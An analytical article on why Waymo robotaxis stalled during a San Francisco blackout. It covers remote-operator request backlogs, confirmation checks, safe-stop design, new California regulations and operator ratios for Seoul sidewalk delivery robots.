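Between about 3 and 8 p.m., emergency dispatchers called the hotline 31 times and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. They were also handling 43% more emergency calls than on an average day. The hotline had failed before without a blackout. On one day in June 2025, dispatchers made five calls totalling 38 minutes and got no effective response.

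Suspending the taxi service at 5:55 p.m. stopped new trips but left the cars on the streets. Many presumably still had to drive through intersections where the traffic lights were out to reach a depot or a place to park, which may be why reports to the city peaked afterwards.

### Why a rule that is safe for one car fails for a fleet

If one car is unsure about a dark traffic signal, it is sensible for it to wait a few seconds for an operator. Suppose a fleet normally sends 10 such requests a minute and its operators can answer 20. If the cars run into difficulty independently, more than 20 requests will arrive in only about one minute in 600, and the operators will catch up almost at once. As the fleet grows, the number of independent requests per minute also varies less relative to its average. A growing company can therefore give each operator more cars and still answer promptly on ordinary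 days.

During a blackout, many cars need help for the same reason, so their requests arrive together. In a hypothetical example, ten operators who each take 30 seconds per answer can clear 20 requests a minute. If a blackout brings in 25 requests a minute, the backlog grows by five cars a minute.

| Minutes since the surge began | Cars waiting | Wait for the next car |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 1.25 minutes |
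| 30 | 150 | 7.5 minutes |
| 55 | 275 | 13.75 minutes |

The last row uses the time between the surge in requests and the suspension of service in San Francisco. Requests only 25% above what the operators can handle are enough to produce these waits.

The basic expected-cost rule gives each question a fixed cost, which is badly wrong here. Each extra request takes three seconds of the team's capacity, so every car that joins the queue later waits three seconds longer. If the overload lasts another half hour, 750 more cars will join. One unnecessary question then adds more than 37 minutes of waiting in total, much of it spent blocking other people's cars and buses.

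The example assumes that requests keep arriving at 25 a minute, but a waiting car might not send new ones. If the requests came from 500 cars that each asked once per 20 minutes of driving, the backlog would level off at 100 stopped cars, a fifth of the fleet. Congestion, however, adds requests, because stopped cars create awkward situations that make other cars ask for help.

The published figures suggest a shortage of agents wasn't the whole problem in San Francisco. If all 7,000 crossings had taken place between 1:09 and 5:55 p.m. and each had needed an answer, they would have produced about 25 requests a minute. The 70 agents Waymo reported having on duty two months later could have answered 140 a minute at 30 seconds each. Either the answers took much longer than that, many of the requests came at once, or the system was slow to route them to free agents. Agents also had to help the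 rest of the fleet, and Waymo may have had fewer of them in December.

Before Waymo gave its account, Smith suggested in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that poor handling of the queue was one possible explanation. He had seen inadequate systems for sorting and assigning requests elsewhere in the industry, and warned that they can cause longer delays than a lack of staff alone. He also noticed pictures of robotaxis blocking each other. If agents answer requests in order of arrival, they may clear a car to go while the one in front of it is still waiting. They should answer the front car first, but software that treats every car separately can't identify it. Fong's rover system already ranked questions by urgency, though it had only two robots.

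### Getting the answers out faster

Waymo now has an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. In the example, an alert after five minutes would come when 25 cars were waiting instead of 275. Someone must still act on it, for instance by calling in more operators. Three extra operators would raise the team's capacity to 26 requests a minute, slightly faster than requests arrive. No backlog would form if they started with the surge, but if they joined half an hour later, the team would need another two and a half hours to clear the 150 cars already waiting.

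Waymo can also mark a district as blacked out, so that its cars treat dark signals as likely there. This makes a car's reports of dark signals more reliable. Suppose that on an ordinary day one signal in 1,000 is dark, and that the car's software recognises 99% of dark signals but also reports one working signal in 1,000 as dark. Its reports of dark signals are then right only about half the time, so it is reasonable for the car to ask for confirmation. In a district where 80% of the signals have lost power, the same report is right more than 99.9% of the time, so the car can skip the question without a greater risk of misreading the signal.

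The information has to stay current, though. Power may return street by street, and a car with outdated blackout information will accept a false report that a traffic light is out. It would stop, take its turn and drive out in front of traffic with a green light.

One answer could also serve many cars. If the 150 waiting cars in the example are at 30 intersections, operators could confirm 30 dark signals in a minute and a half instead of answering every car in seven and a half. A mistake would then affect five cars on average, so it might be worth having two operators check each signal, which would take three minutes. The shared answer should expire after a few minutes in case the power comes back. It also can't cover things that differ for each car, such as whether a pedestrian is crossing.

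### What fewer confirmations could cost

Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks out of caution in its early days and is now adapting them to its present scale. Removing a check saves time but also removes whatever protection the agent provided. Knowing that the power is out isn't enough to tell whether it is safe to go, because other drivers may not stop at a dark signal, and police were directing traffic by hand at some intersections.

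The size of the loss depends on how often an agent prevents a bad crossing, and Waymo hasn't published that figure. If it is once in 1,000 requests, dropping the check on 7,000 crossings would lead to seven bad ones. If each check takes ten seconds, the wait totals about 19 hours, or less than three hours for each bad crossing prevented. That is probably worth it if a bad crossing could cause a collision. If each check takes seven and a half minutes, the total is 875 hours, or 125 hours per bad crossing prevented, and the waiting cars may block ambulances for some of that time.

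A fixed rule for when to ask can't suit both conditions. The software could send each car the current queue length, and the car could ask fewer questions as the wait grows. But a car that is still highly uncertain shouldn't drive on just because an answer would take too long. It needs somewhere to wait.

### Somewhere to wait

A seven-minute wait that is a nuisance to a passenger at the kerb can hold up a whole street when the car is at the front of a line of traffic. Smith argues that this difference should affect how engineers classify the vehicle. In the industry's standard scheme, a level 4 system must bring itself to a safe stop when it can't continue, whereas a level 3 system can rely on a person to take over. A car that pauses in a traffic lane to wait for help, in a way a human driver would not, would arguably belong in level 3. Smith has pressed for four years for the standard to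 set a minimum for what counts as a safe stop.

By the time a car reaches a dark signal, it is usually too late to pull over. It has traffic behind it, and the nearest free kerb may be across the intersection it is waiting for permission to cross. It would have to decide a block earlier. A car that has information about a blackout ahead and a long queue for answers could turn off, park, or take a route that avoids the signal. Kerb space would run out if hundreds of cars did this at once, so the company would also need to stop accepting trips early and spread the cars out.

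Unlike the other remedies, a safe waiting place doesn't need a working network. Smith points out that if the blackout had brought down wireless communication, the cars could not have received any help. Nor could they have received a notice about the outage or an answer shared between cars. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, the engineer Philip Koopman calls for proof that robotaxis could cope with an earthquake, and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road-safety regulator, wants companies to have backup remote operations. Both favour extra permit requirements for large fleets. Backup operators would help with a surge in requests only if the cars could still reach them.

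### What regulators have required since

California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announces rules that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted on 28 April 2026. Several of them bear on what went wrong in San Francisco:

- Companies must respond to calls from first responders within 30 seconds.
- Local emergency officials can close an area to driverless cars, and companies must direct their fleets to leave it within two minutes of getting the message.
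- Companies must report when vehicles become immobilized.
- The department can limit the size of a company's fleet or where it operates.

Under the rules, California DMV also applies standards for remote assistants to fleets in commercial service. The emergency provisions came into force on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. The department had put the proposed rules out for comment in April 2025, before the blackout, and revised them again in January 2026, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*.

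The 30-second rule directly addresses the problem with the hotline, provided that the person who picks up can get the car moved. The two-minute rule may be weaker in practice. When firefighters went to a fire near Grant Avenue during the blackout, the city sent companies messages at 5:32 and 5:37 p.m. telling them to avoid the area. At 5:43, dispatchers were calling Waymo about a car fully blocking the street. Within two minutes, a company can tell its cars to leave, but a car waiting for permission to cross an intersection may not be able to do so.

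The reporting rule could also have a gap. The department's explanation links immobilization to manual intervention, such as a person getting in and driving the car away. If only stops that end that way count, the reports would omit almost all of the 1,593 stops, because those cars eventually drove on by themselves. A rule aimed at request backlogs would require companies to report how long and where cars waited for answers.

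SFMTA asked the California Public Utilities Commission for more: emergency plans that match the size of each fleet, joint exercises with the city, and data on where cars stop and for how long. The commission's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposed decision from September in the same proceeding, covers permits, airports and purpose-built vehicles. It has no section on outages or stoppages, but the proceeding remains open.

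### Twenty delivery robots to one operator

Sidewalk delivery companies face the same staffing problem with slower machines. *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone* (Rojas, 2026) describes a service in Seoul where each operator supervises more than 20 robots. Rojas took his figures from *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help* (Lee, 2026), and Lee took them from a 2 December announcement by Woowa Brothers, which runs the robots.

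Rojas's full headline adds a claim to Lee's account, that remote staff steer the robot through every crosswalk. Lee reports only that operators get a task when a robot needs help. The numbers don't fit the headline either, because 0.8% of the distance on a two-kilometre trip is 16 metres, about the width of one large road.

변 (2026), in *배민, 로봇 '딜리' 상용화 2년차…라이더 파트너로 키운다*, gives more detail on the staffing.

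| Date | Robots per operator |
|---|---|
| February 2025, at launch | 2 to 3 |
| April 2026 | more than 10 |
| December 2026 | more than 20 |

At launch, operators had to watch their robots on a screen all the time. The system now calls them in only when needed, so the ratio would probably have risen even if the robots had not improved. The robots do seem to have improved, since Lee reports that interventions per delivery have fallen to about an eighth of their initial level. But the company doesn't give that initial level, so the current rate could be one intervention per delivery or one in every twenty deliveries.

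Measuring autonomy by distance also leaves out time spent waiting. A robot that stands at a kerb for ten minutes until an operator answers, then drives on by itself, has covered 100% of its route without human control. Most of the Waymo cars that got stuck in San Francisco would have scored very well by this measure.

On an ordinary day, one operator for 20 robots looks manageable. The robots drive about 7,000 kilometres a month, so the 0.8% that operators steer is 56 kilometres, or less than two a day. At a walking pace of four kilometres an hour, that is about half an hour of steering in a 14-hour day, plus the time needed to see what is wrong. But 변 puts the fleet at 20 robots, so the 20-to-one ratio means only that one person can cover the whole fleet. We can't tell from these figures whether that person could also handle 40.

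Other companies' figures are hard to compare with these. Sherwood News reports that robots from the American company Serve ask a supervisor for "a second opinion or for guidance" when something is ambiguous. It also reports Serve's estimate that the robots can handle over 80% of their environment by themselves, which isn't the same as a share of distance travelled. Serve has since said that new navigation software cut interventions by a third, according to Rojas, but that doesn't show how many remain. Serve's rival Coco has people drive its robots remotely with game controllers.

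All of Woowa's robots work within about 2.5 kilometres of one shop, so the same snowfall or power cut could stop them all. If 20 robots asked for help at once and each needed 30 seconds, the last would wait nine and a half minutes. If each needed three minutes of steering, it would wait 57 minutes. Bad weather is the most likely cause of so many requests at once. In 전 (2026), in *[인터뷰] "2~3년뒤 로봇배달 대중화⋯라이더와 공존시대 연다*, Woowa's head of robotics, Kim Byung-oh, says the company is still improving how the robots drive in bad weather. He also wants them to take over deliveries in such weather, when human riders find it hard to work. Orders and requests for help could therefore peak at the same time.

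A stuck delivery robot does less harm than a stuck car, and a passer-by can often move it. Rojas mentions a study of online videos in which seven pedestrians pushed one that had got stuck. Someone in a wheelchair may not be able to push the robot aside or get past it, so it should also wait where it leaves the path clear.
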